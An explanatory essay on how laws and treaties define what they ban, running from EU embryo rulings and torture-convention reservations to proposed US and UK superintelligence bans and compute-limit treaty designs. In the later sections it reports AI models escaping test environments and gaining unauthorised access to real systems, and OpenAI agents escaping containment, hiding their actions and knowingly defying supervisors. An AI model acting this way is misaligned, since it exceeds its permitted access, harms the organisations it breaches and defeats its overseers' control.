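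In *International Stem Cell Corporation v Comptroller General of Patents* (2014), the CJEU narrowed the definition of an embryo. An unfertilised egg that starts to divide now counts as an embryo only if it also has the "inherent capacity of developing into a human being". The CJEU left the British court to decide whether the company's eggs had this capacity, using knowledge that international medical science had sufficiently tried and tested. Minssen and Nordberg describe the ruling as a crucial limitation of the earlier one.

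The CJEU set the threshold, as a dangerous-capability rule would, and the national court decided whether particular cells crossed it. Two national courts could still disagree about the same cells, and inventors could then favour the more lenient court. But the disagreement would be about evidence, which scientists can check, and neither court could rely on its own country's view of when life begins.

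This arrangement also works better as science advances. According to a commentary in the Cambridge International Law Journal, whether such an egg counts as an embryo depends on what scientists know when the court decides. If researchers found a way to make one develop to birth, it would become an embryo in law without anyone amending the directive. The company had anticipated this problem and excluded further genetic manipulation from its applications.

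The mistaken classification applied in every member state for 38 months. Any uniform definition that includes a finding of fact carries this risk. The mistake was unusually easy to correct because everyone who sent the CJEU written observations in the second case agreed on the science. National evaluators applying a common threshold to an AI model would have less agreement to rely on.

### When states keep their latitude

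The European Court of Human Rights belongs to the Council of Europe and applies the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 2 of the convention protects "everyone's right to life" without specifying when life begins. The court faced that question in the case of a Frenchwoman who had lost a healthy pregnancy through a doctor's error. She argued that France had to treat the loss as a crime against the unborn child, but France's highest criminal court had ruled three times that unintentional homicide did not cover a foetus.

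In *Vo v. France* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights left each state to decide when the right to life begins, a kind of latitude it calls the margin of appreciation. It did so because most states had not settled the question at home and there was no European consensus on the scientific or legal definition of the beginning of life. As evidence, the court cited the cloning protocol, among other texts, so a compromise in one treaty came to support national discretion under another.

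The judges still reviewed France's conduct. They assumed for the sake of argument that Article 2 applied, and concluded that the woman had an effective legal remedy because she could have sued the hospital for damages with a fair chance of success. Goldman (2020), in *Vo v France and Fetal Rights*, calls the judgment a "decision not to decide" and argues that difficulty does not excuse judges from interpreting the convention. The criticism is fair, since the woman never learned whether Article 2 covered her loss. But a ruling that a foetus was a person could have cast doubt on abortion laws in much of Europe.

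The margin narrows when European states come to agree, or when a restriction affects an especially important part of someone's identity or private life. Between 1986 and 1998, the court repeatedly allowed Britain to refuse full legal recognition to transgender people, partly because European practice varied. In *Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (2002), it found a violation, citing a continuing international trend towards recognition.

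But agreement among most states does not always narrow the margin. In *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), three women challenged Ireland's abortion restrictions under the right to private life, as Kirchner explains in *The Personal Scope of the Right to Life Under Article 2(1)*. Most European states allowed abortion on broader grounds, but the judges still gave Ireland wide latitude because states disagreed about when life begins. They ruled for only one of the women, who feared that her pregnancy endangered her life. Irish law permitted abortion in that situation but gave her no workable way to establish that she qualified.

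A court that took the same approach to a ban on a new technology would probably give states a wide margin at first, because few would have settled laws to compare. It could limit an unusually narrow definition once other states had converged on a stricter one, but the technology might already be in use by then.

### A definition that nothing meets

Most treaties have no court of this kind, but the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) still limit what a state can do with a treaty's wording.

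Suppose a treaty bans the release of any AI model that gives novices "substantial help" in making a known biological weapon. One state then passes a law that counts help as substantial only if every novice in a trial completes every step. No model meets that definition, so the state's developers may release any model under that law.

If the treaty leaves "substantial help" undefined and does not refer to national law, the other parties have a strong case. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its terms and in the light of its object and purpose. "Substantial" does not ordinarily mean "complete", and a reading that permits every model defeats the purpose of a ban. If the meaning is still unclear, Article 32 allows the parties to consult the negotiating records. Article 27 forbids the state from using its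 own statute to justify a failure to perform the treaty.

When it joins, the state might instead attach its definition as a reservation, which changes or excludes part of a treaty for that state. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties prohibits reservations that are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and a reservation that left the central ban with no effect would almost certainly be incompatible.

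The case against a state is much weaker if the treaty leaves the definition of "substantial help" to national law. Article 27, which bars a state from using its own law to excuse a breach, is then of little use because the state is following the treaty when it sets its own definition. Article 26 still requires the state to perform the treaty in good faith, and a definition that no model could ever meet is hard to defend as good faith. But if the state required a gain of 60 percentage points when the best models gave 12, it could say that it was waiting for stronger evidence of danger. The other parties would struggle to prove bad faith, even though this definition would also permit every model available at the time.

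A state's duty of good faith also applies before it ratifies a treaty. Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it makes clear that it will not join. The Netherlands has had this obligation under the cloning protocol since it signed in 1998.

These rules depend on other governments to object. Under Article 20, a state that raises no objection to a reservation within twelve months generally counts as accepting it. Even if it objects, the treaty usually takes effect between the two states. Under Article 21, the disputed provision then does not apply between them to the extent of the reservation, so the reserving state gets much of what it wanted. Parties can also weaken a term together. If they all adopted lax definitions and accepted one another's, that practice would count as evidence of the term's meaning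 under Article 31.

### Narrower versions of torture

The Convention against Torture of 1984 defines torture as severe physical or mental pain that someone inflicts intentionally, for purposes such as getting a confession or punishing a person, with the involvement or acquiescence of a public official. The definition excludes pain that results only from "lawful sanctions".

That exception does not define "lawful", so a state could exempt almost any punishment by making it lawful at home. The United Nations' treaty record for the *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* shows that the Netherlands and Luxembourg recognise only sanctions that are also lawful under international law. The United Arab Emirates, however, declared that sanctions lawful under national law are not torture. It is one of several states among the 176 parties that have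 tied the definition to their own law.

| State | How it limited the definition | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fiji | Accepted it only as expressed in the Fijian constitution | Several states objected; Fiji withdrew the reservation in 2020 |
| Thailand | Tied it to the Thai penal code | Thailand passed a new law and withdrew the declaration in 2023 |
| Botswana | Accepted it only as far as its constitution prohibits torture | Norway and Sweden objected; the reservation remains |
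| Laos | Limited it to torture "as defined in both national law and international law" | Austria and Norway objected; the declaration remains |
| United Arab Emirates | Excluded sanctions lawful under national law | Austria and Belgium objected; the declaration remains |

The objecting governments relied mostly on grounds in the Vienna Convention. Austria complained that a general reference to national law left other states unable to tell what Laos had agreed to. It treated the Lao text as a reservation, although Laos had called it a declaration. Norway went further and said that the treaty bound Laos without the benefit of its reservation. This would make an objection much more powerful than Article 21 suggests, but Norway cannot impose its view on Laos. The European Court of Human Rights did have the power to bind a state in a similar dispute in 1988, when it ruled a Swiss declaration invalid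 and held Switzerland to the full text.

The Committee against Torture, a body of ten independent experts, reviews reports from the parties to the Convention against Torture. Its *General Comment No. 2* (2007) warns that serious differences between national definitions and the convention's create "actual or potential loopholes for impunity". States must criminalise at least everything the convention defines as torture, though they may use a broader definition. The Committee also recognised that a state can copy the treaty's words and then narrow them through other laws or court decisions, so it asks every part of a government to follow the international definition.

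Thailand joined the Convention against Torture in 2007 and submitted its first report five years late, according to the Committee against Torture's *Concluding observations on the initial report of Thailand* (2014). By then it had pledged to bring its criminal law into line with the convention. It enacted a law against torture and enforced disappearance in 2022. UN Geneva's *In Dialogue with Thailand, Experts of the Committee against Torture Welcome New* (2024) reports that the committee's experts welcomed the law at their next review. The first review was probably only one of the law's causes. In August 2021, a leaked video of Thai police officers suffocating a suspect with plastic bags also increased pressure on parliament to act.

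The new Thai definition is still narrower than the convention's. The Thai human rights group CrCF (2024) reports the Committee's concern that the law covers only four purposes, whereas the convention gives its purposes as examples. Hurting a detainee purely to humiliate them might therefore not count as torture under Thai law. In February 2025 the International Commission of Jurists was still calling for Thailand to close significant gaps in the law (ICJ 2025). The World Organisation Against Torture visited Bangkok in May 2026 to see how Thailand was carrying out the recommendations (OMCT's *Thailand* (2026)).

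Botswana has refused to change its position. Its constitution exempts punishments that were lawful just before the constitution took effect, and its reservation carries this exemption into the treaty. The Committee against Torture first reviewed Botswana in 2022, almost 22 years after Botswana ratified the treaty. UN Geneva's *Experts of the Committee against Torture Commend Botswana* (2022) reports that the justice minister confirmed that the reservation permits corporal punishment and the death penalty. An expert suggested amending the constitution, but the delegation replied that Botswana could not withdraw the reservation because it enabled the country to be a party. The Committee's *List of issues prior to submission of the second periodic report* (2025) records that Botswana has not followed the recommendation on its reservation.

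Botswana's answer is partly convincing, because a state outside the treaty would not have to report to the Committee. But Botswana's constitution still determines what it has promised the convention's other parties. Governments with strong protections can also have narrow definitions. The Norwegian Human Rights Institution's *Definition of torture* shows that the Committee has asked Norway to reconsider its definition.

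### Jurisdiction, complainants and evidence

The CJEU could impose one meaning on every member state because none of them can opt out of its jurisdiction. Under the Convention against Torture, a party can take a dispute over interpretation to the International Court of Justice if arbitration fails, but about 30 parties, including China, France and the United States, have rejected the court's jurisdiction. Many have also refused to let the Committee against Torture open inquiries into systematic torture. Syria refused inquiries but accepted the court's jurisdiction, so Canada and the Netherlands were able to sue it there in 2023. Resolution 1373 created no court to review national definitions of terrorism, which left review to regional courts where they existed. A Turkish student convicted under a broad definition could apply to the European Court of Human Rights, but an Ethiopian journalist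 had no equivalent court.

Someone must also be able and willing to bring a case. In the patent disputes, a campaign group challenged a definition it thought too narrow, and a company later challenged one it thought too broad. Governments are less likely to bring cases, because suing another state is expensive and invites retaliation. Botswana has not opted out of the International Court of Justice, so another party could in principle challenge its definition there. If a ban is meant to prevent a disaster, there are no victims until it fails, so its drafters would have to give someone else, such as a treaty body or a whistleblower, the right to complain.

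Finally, a court needs facts it can examine. Judges could see how Brüstle's cells were made because a patent application describes the invention. Governments can keep other definitions and their effects secret. In August 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised the White House that physical pain had to be comparable to that of organ failure or death to count as torture under the American statute. The government withdrew the advice in 2004, after newspapers obtained it.

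Judges would need an unreleased AI model's test results, and probably access to the model, to tell whether a national definition had allowed a banned system. If the state withheld both, other governments could still argue that its definition was too narrow, but they could not show that it had allowed a banned system.

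## How proposed bans on superintelligence define what they ban

In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London proposed national bans on superintelligence. The American bill defines it mainly by comparison with human ability, and the British one by whether a system could overpower the state. Both bills also restrict precursors, which are abilities or activities that could lead to superintelligence. These restrictions would affect developers long before the main definitions did.

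### Better than people at most things

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and changed its central definition before introducing it later that month. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, referred instead to an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

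The change could decide whether a system is legal. Suppose officials divide intellectual work into 100 domains and find that a system exceeds people in 45 and matches them in another 30. It matches or exceeds people in 75 domains, which is surely a broad range, but it exceeds them in fewer than half.

Officials would also have to decide which people to compare an AI with. Sanders and Casar don't specify in their summaries whether they mean an average adult, an expert or the best person in each field. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords in January that the best definition of superintelligence came from a Google DeepMind paper, which ranks AI on five levels, from that of an unskilled person to superhuman.

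A system also counts as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government. It could meet this part of the definition without outperforming people at most tasks.

The precursor rules are much broader. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* names others, including evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and improving the design of chemical, biological or nuclear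 weapons.

The bill would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Congress could therefore prolong the pause indefinitely by not funding the department.

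After the pause, the department would license developers and approve their models before release. It could also order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

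Both versions of the bill are still in committee. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and one of the original sponsors, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wants a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will probably lapse before then, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

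### Able to overpower the state

The British bill has even less chance of becoming law. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely pass because Parliament gives them little time, as Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer. The group's *UK ASI Draft Bill* calls a domestic ban a first step towards an international agreement.

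ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage British security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention human intelligence. It is closer to what people fear than a count of the domains in which a system outperforms humans. Writing better poetry than anyone alive would not be enough to qualify, and a system that could disable the army would qualify even if it were mediocre at most things.

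Whether a system counts as superintelligent also depends on which country applies the definition. A British military system that could defeat any foreign army but reliably obeyed British commanders might not count in Britain, though it would in every other country with the same law. The draft ban does cover the British government as well as companies.

The Home Secretary would monitor who buys large amounts of computing power, and would have to restrict four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. A model has one of these skills only if it can use it "independently", but its use still counts as independent if a person merely carries out its instructions. So if novices in a weapons-related trial only followed the model's instructions step by step, the model could count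 as having developed the weapon itself.

Training designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill is an offence, but having the skill is not. A court would ask whether an expert evaluator would see a meaningful increase in ability. The Home Secretary could specify test scores as evidence of an improvement, but not conclusive evidence.

The offence depends on improvement, regardless of how capable the model is. A small developer that trained its model to raise the model's success rate on a hacking test from 1 to 10 per cent would commit the offence, while a market leader whose model stayed at 60 per cent would not. Good intentions are no defence, so a security company that trained a model to find flaws before criminals did would also risk prosecution.

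The draft prohibits work towards automated AI research outright, but only for AI that acts with "material autonomy", which means that no person has specified or approved its aims, designs or methods before each important stage. A laboratory could therefore avoid the ban by having AI do all the research and an employee approve each stage. The draft does not count "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when it deals with precursor skills, but the research clause lacks that exclusion, and this is where developers would probably most need such involvement to count.

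An individual could go to prison for life. A company could pay £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would normally have to order the model destroyed. The Home Secretary could also stop dangerous work for up to six months at a time, even if nobody had broken the law.

### One model under both bills

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is a useful test because Anthropic judged that it did not, on its own, cross the company's threshold for automated AI research.

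| | American bill | British draft |
|---|---|---|
| Is it superintelligent? | Arguable | Almost certainly not |
| Does it have a precursor ability? | Yes, probably more than one | Yes, at least hacking |
| Could Anthropic keep running it? | No | Yes, unless the Home Secretary intervened |
| Could Anthropic train it to hack better? | No | Not in Britain |

The evidence is strongest for hacking. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, completed a simulated takeover of a corporate network, and Mythos 5.2 is presumably at least as capable. MeriTalk also reports that Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by outside evaluators and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. If the bill covers the ability itself, a prosecutor would not need to prove that Mythos 5.2 had attacked anyone.

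On AI research, Anthropic could dispute the word "greatly". METR attributed most of the company's recent speed-up to its use of its own AI, but that estimate covers all of Anthropic's models together. "Automate" is harder to dispute, because a model that designs an experiment, runs it and interprets the result has automated part of the research process, and the quoted text doesn't specify how much of the process counts.

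Nobody has published evidence that Mythos 5.2 could overcome the British army or police, so it should fall outside the British draft's definition of superintelligence. The draft also applies only when a substantial part of an activity takes place in Britain, so Anthropic would commit no offence by training the next version entirely in America, however much better the model became at hacking.

### Does the American bill ban today's models?

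Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that it does, citing the sponsors' September press release. In that release, Sanders and Casar said that AI models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list of precursors. Reason also objects that the bill punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and that it mentions recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly building better AI) only once and never defines it.

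The sponsors' public statements suggest that they would accept the first point but deny that it is a flaw. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, such as developing biochemical weapons or letting AI rather than humans develop new AI. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar described recursive self-improvement as a critical target, and Sanders said he would rather be called an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel". In the sponsors' summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after making it safer.

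Reason is right about the bill's text, and the definition of superintelligence is therefore almost redundant. Any system that could disempower humanity would almost certainly have one of the six precursor characteristics, so the bill would already ban it. The meaning legislators give to "most domains" might not change which models a company is allowed to build.

Casar's explanations are narrower than the bill. In an interview transcribed in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence as AI that people can no longer control or turn off. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, and thought it might attract some Republicans. Such a bill would have to define recursive self-improvement, which the current bill does not. If it used Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, it might already apply to Anthropic. Anthropic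 declared that threshold met the same month, although METR's central estimate was a speed-up of 1.9 times. A threshold of five times the usual pace, as in the proposed common minimum, would not apply to Anthropic yet.

Others object more to the ban's duration than to its definition. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, and supports an AI agency, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. A rough definition can be acceptable in a temporary rule, because legislators must review the rule when it expires.

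### A compute limit instead of a definition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if developers built it with current methods. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but governments would not have to decide whether a system fits that description. Instead, they would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23. They would also monitor runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

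The main reason for using compute is that governments that don't trust each other can check it. Inspectors can count chips and examine how their owners use them, whereas they would need access to a rival's most secret models to test their abilities. The limit on chips also leaves a margin. Sixteen chips that each do 10^15 operations a second, at 40 per cent of full speed, would need

10^24 / (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

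or about five years, to reach the training limit. Someone with fewer chips could hide them but couldn't do much with them quickly.

The training limit is very low. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the limit, so OpenAI could not legally train its leading 2023 model again by the same methods. MIRI wants to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people know how to build it safely. Since nobody knows how much compute a superintelligent system would need, a limit far below current practice suits that aim, though a government that thinks the danger is remote would see it as an enormous sacrifice.

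Better algorithms would gradually make this limit ineffective, as they would any fixed compute threshold, so MIRI would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This addition is sensible, but it brings back the problem of defining what is banned. A method for training a model to read X-rays with less compute might also reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, and the parties would have to decide whether the method's inventors had broken the treaty.

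### Red lines that governments have yet to draw

The Global Call for AI Red Lines leaves governments to choose what to ban and how to define it. Its organisers launched it at the United Nations in September 2025 with the support of more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it, and gave examples such as AI copying itself without permission or controlling nuclear weapons.

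This helped the campaign attract people who disagree about which dangers matter most. Someone worried about mass surveillance could sign the same text as someone worried about extinction. But it postponed the hardest part, and governments still haven't reached an agreement, though the deadline is only weeks away.

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the United Nations discussed the subject again in September 2026, when technology executives urged it to act. President Trump told the General Assembly that week, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Trump used the word to mean AI in general, so the speech mainly shows how easily governments could sign a text about superintelligence while meaning different things by the term.

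Britain's government has not proposed a ban either. In January, Lord Hunt asked what plans it had for an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Sobel's bill would require the Home Secretary to seek a treaty against superintelligence, with inspections and limits on precursors. Read literally, the bill would commit Britain to persuading other countries to ban systems that threaten British security, so negotiators would need a new definition from the start.

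### Can anyone define it well enough?

Critics of a ban can point out that governments don't claim to know what superintelligence is. A British minister quoted by Westminster Brief said that its definition, and whether anyone can achieve it, were subjects of "ongoing debate". Legislators who support a ban have not settled on one definition either. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, an earlier amendment by Sobel counted a system as superintelligent only if it could compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". The current draft drops the last condition.

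*The problem with defining an AGI*, an essay by a lawyer who wants an effective ban, criticises definitions based on outcomes. If a law bans "whatever could cause extinction", nobody can prove that a system qualifies until it is too late. The essay recommends banning specific precursors, as nuclear treaties do, so that a court can hold a developer liable before a catastrophe.

Advocates can fairly say that some precursors are already observable. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment in the Hugging Face attack, tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. A legislator can decide that such behaviour should stop a project without having a theory of superintelligence.

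However, the nuclear comparison is only partly convincing. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and very highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses. Hacking, persuasion and automated research are harder to measure, and they develop from abilities that customers pay for. A ban on precursors can be clear enough to enforce, but it will prohibit a lot of useful work that would never have led to superintelligence.

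A definition also needs to be more precise when misapplying it has worse consequences. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Republican Josh Hawley, would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, evaluators would look for systems that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape control. These criteria are as vague as Sanders and Casar's, but an official who misapplied them would mostly cause an unnecessary evaluation, while a similar mistake under the Sanders–Casar bill could help send someone to prison.

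### Three designs for a treaty

A treaty on superintelligence could set one numerical threshold for all parties, as MIRI proposes. It could instead adopt a general definition with a list that the parties update, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, or leave the definition to each state, as the European cloning protocol does. These designs would handle two hypothetical cases differently. In the first, a state wants to join but also wants to keep developing its most advanced AI. In the second, a model trained with 8 × 10^23 operations passes every test before its release. Six months later, outsiders connect thousands of copies of it with better tools, and the combined system can break into well-defended networks and resist shutdown.

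A shared numerical limit leaves the reluctant state the least room to dispute definitions. A training run of 2 × 10^24 operations breaks a limit of 10^24, whatever the state thinks the run is for. To get around the limit, the state would have to hide its chips, improve its algorithms or stay out of the treaty. But the limit doesn't cover the model, because its developer stayed below it and the outsiders didn't train the model any further. The parties could lower the limit for future models, but this one would remain legal.

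A general definition covers the model much better if it is based on what a system can do. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons define what they ban by its purpose, which works because few people want nerve gas for peaceful reasons. A company building superintelligence might sincerely want to cure cancer, so a definition based on purpose would permit its work. If the treaty instead bans any system that can escape human control, the model becomes illegal as soon as the combined system gains that ability, even if no list mentions it. The treaty would still have to require the parties to keep testing models after release and to withdraw dangerous ones, but withdrawal would be impossible if the developer had already published the weights.

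The reluctant state could exploit a general definition by withholding its test results and insisting that its system was controllable. It could also delay changes to a list of precursors. The chemical weapons list did not include Novichok agents until 27 months after the Salisbury attack, and AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. A treaty could let additions to the list take effect provisionally while the parties argued, though this would sometimes stop harmless work.

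If each state wrote its own definition, the reluctant state could join at once and change nothing. It could even use MIRI's description and ban only AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, so a system that surpassed people at every task but one would be legal. The other parties would struggle to prove bad faith, because the definition is respectable and comes from people who want a ban. National definitions do let a careful state respond quickly to a model that can attack computers across borders, since its parliament wouldn't have to wait for anyone else. But the model remains dangerous to that state as long as another country allows it.

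Treaty drafters can combine the first two designs. Inspectors would use a compute limit to decide where to look, and a general definition would cover models that proved more dangerous than expected from their training. States could then add stricter definitions of their own, but not looser ones. The reluctant state would probably resist this arrangement more than it would resist national definitions, because it would have to give something up.

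It might therefore refuse to join. Under ControlAI's draft, a treaty would include measures to induce other states to join, and the American bill mentions export controls. Export controls could work on a country that buys its advanced chips abroad, but they would have much less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.
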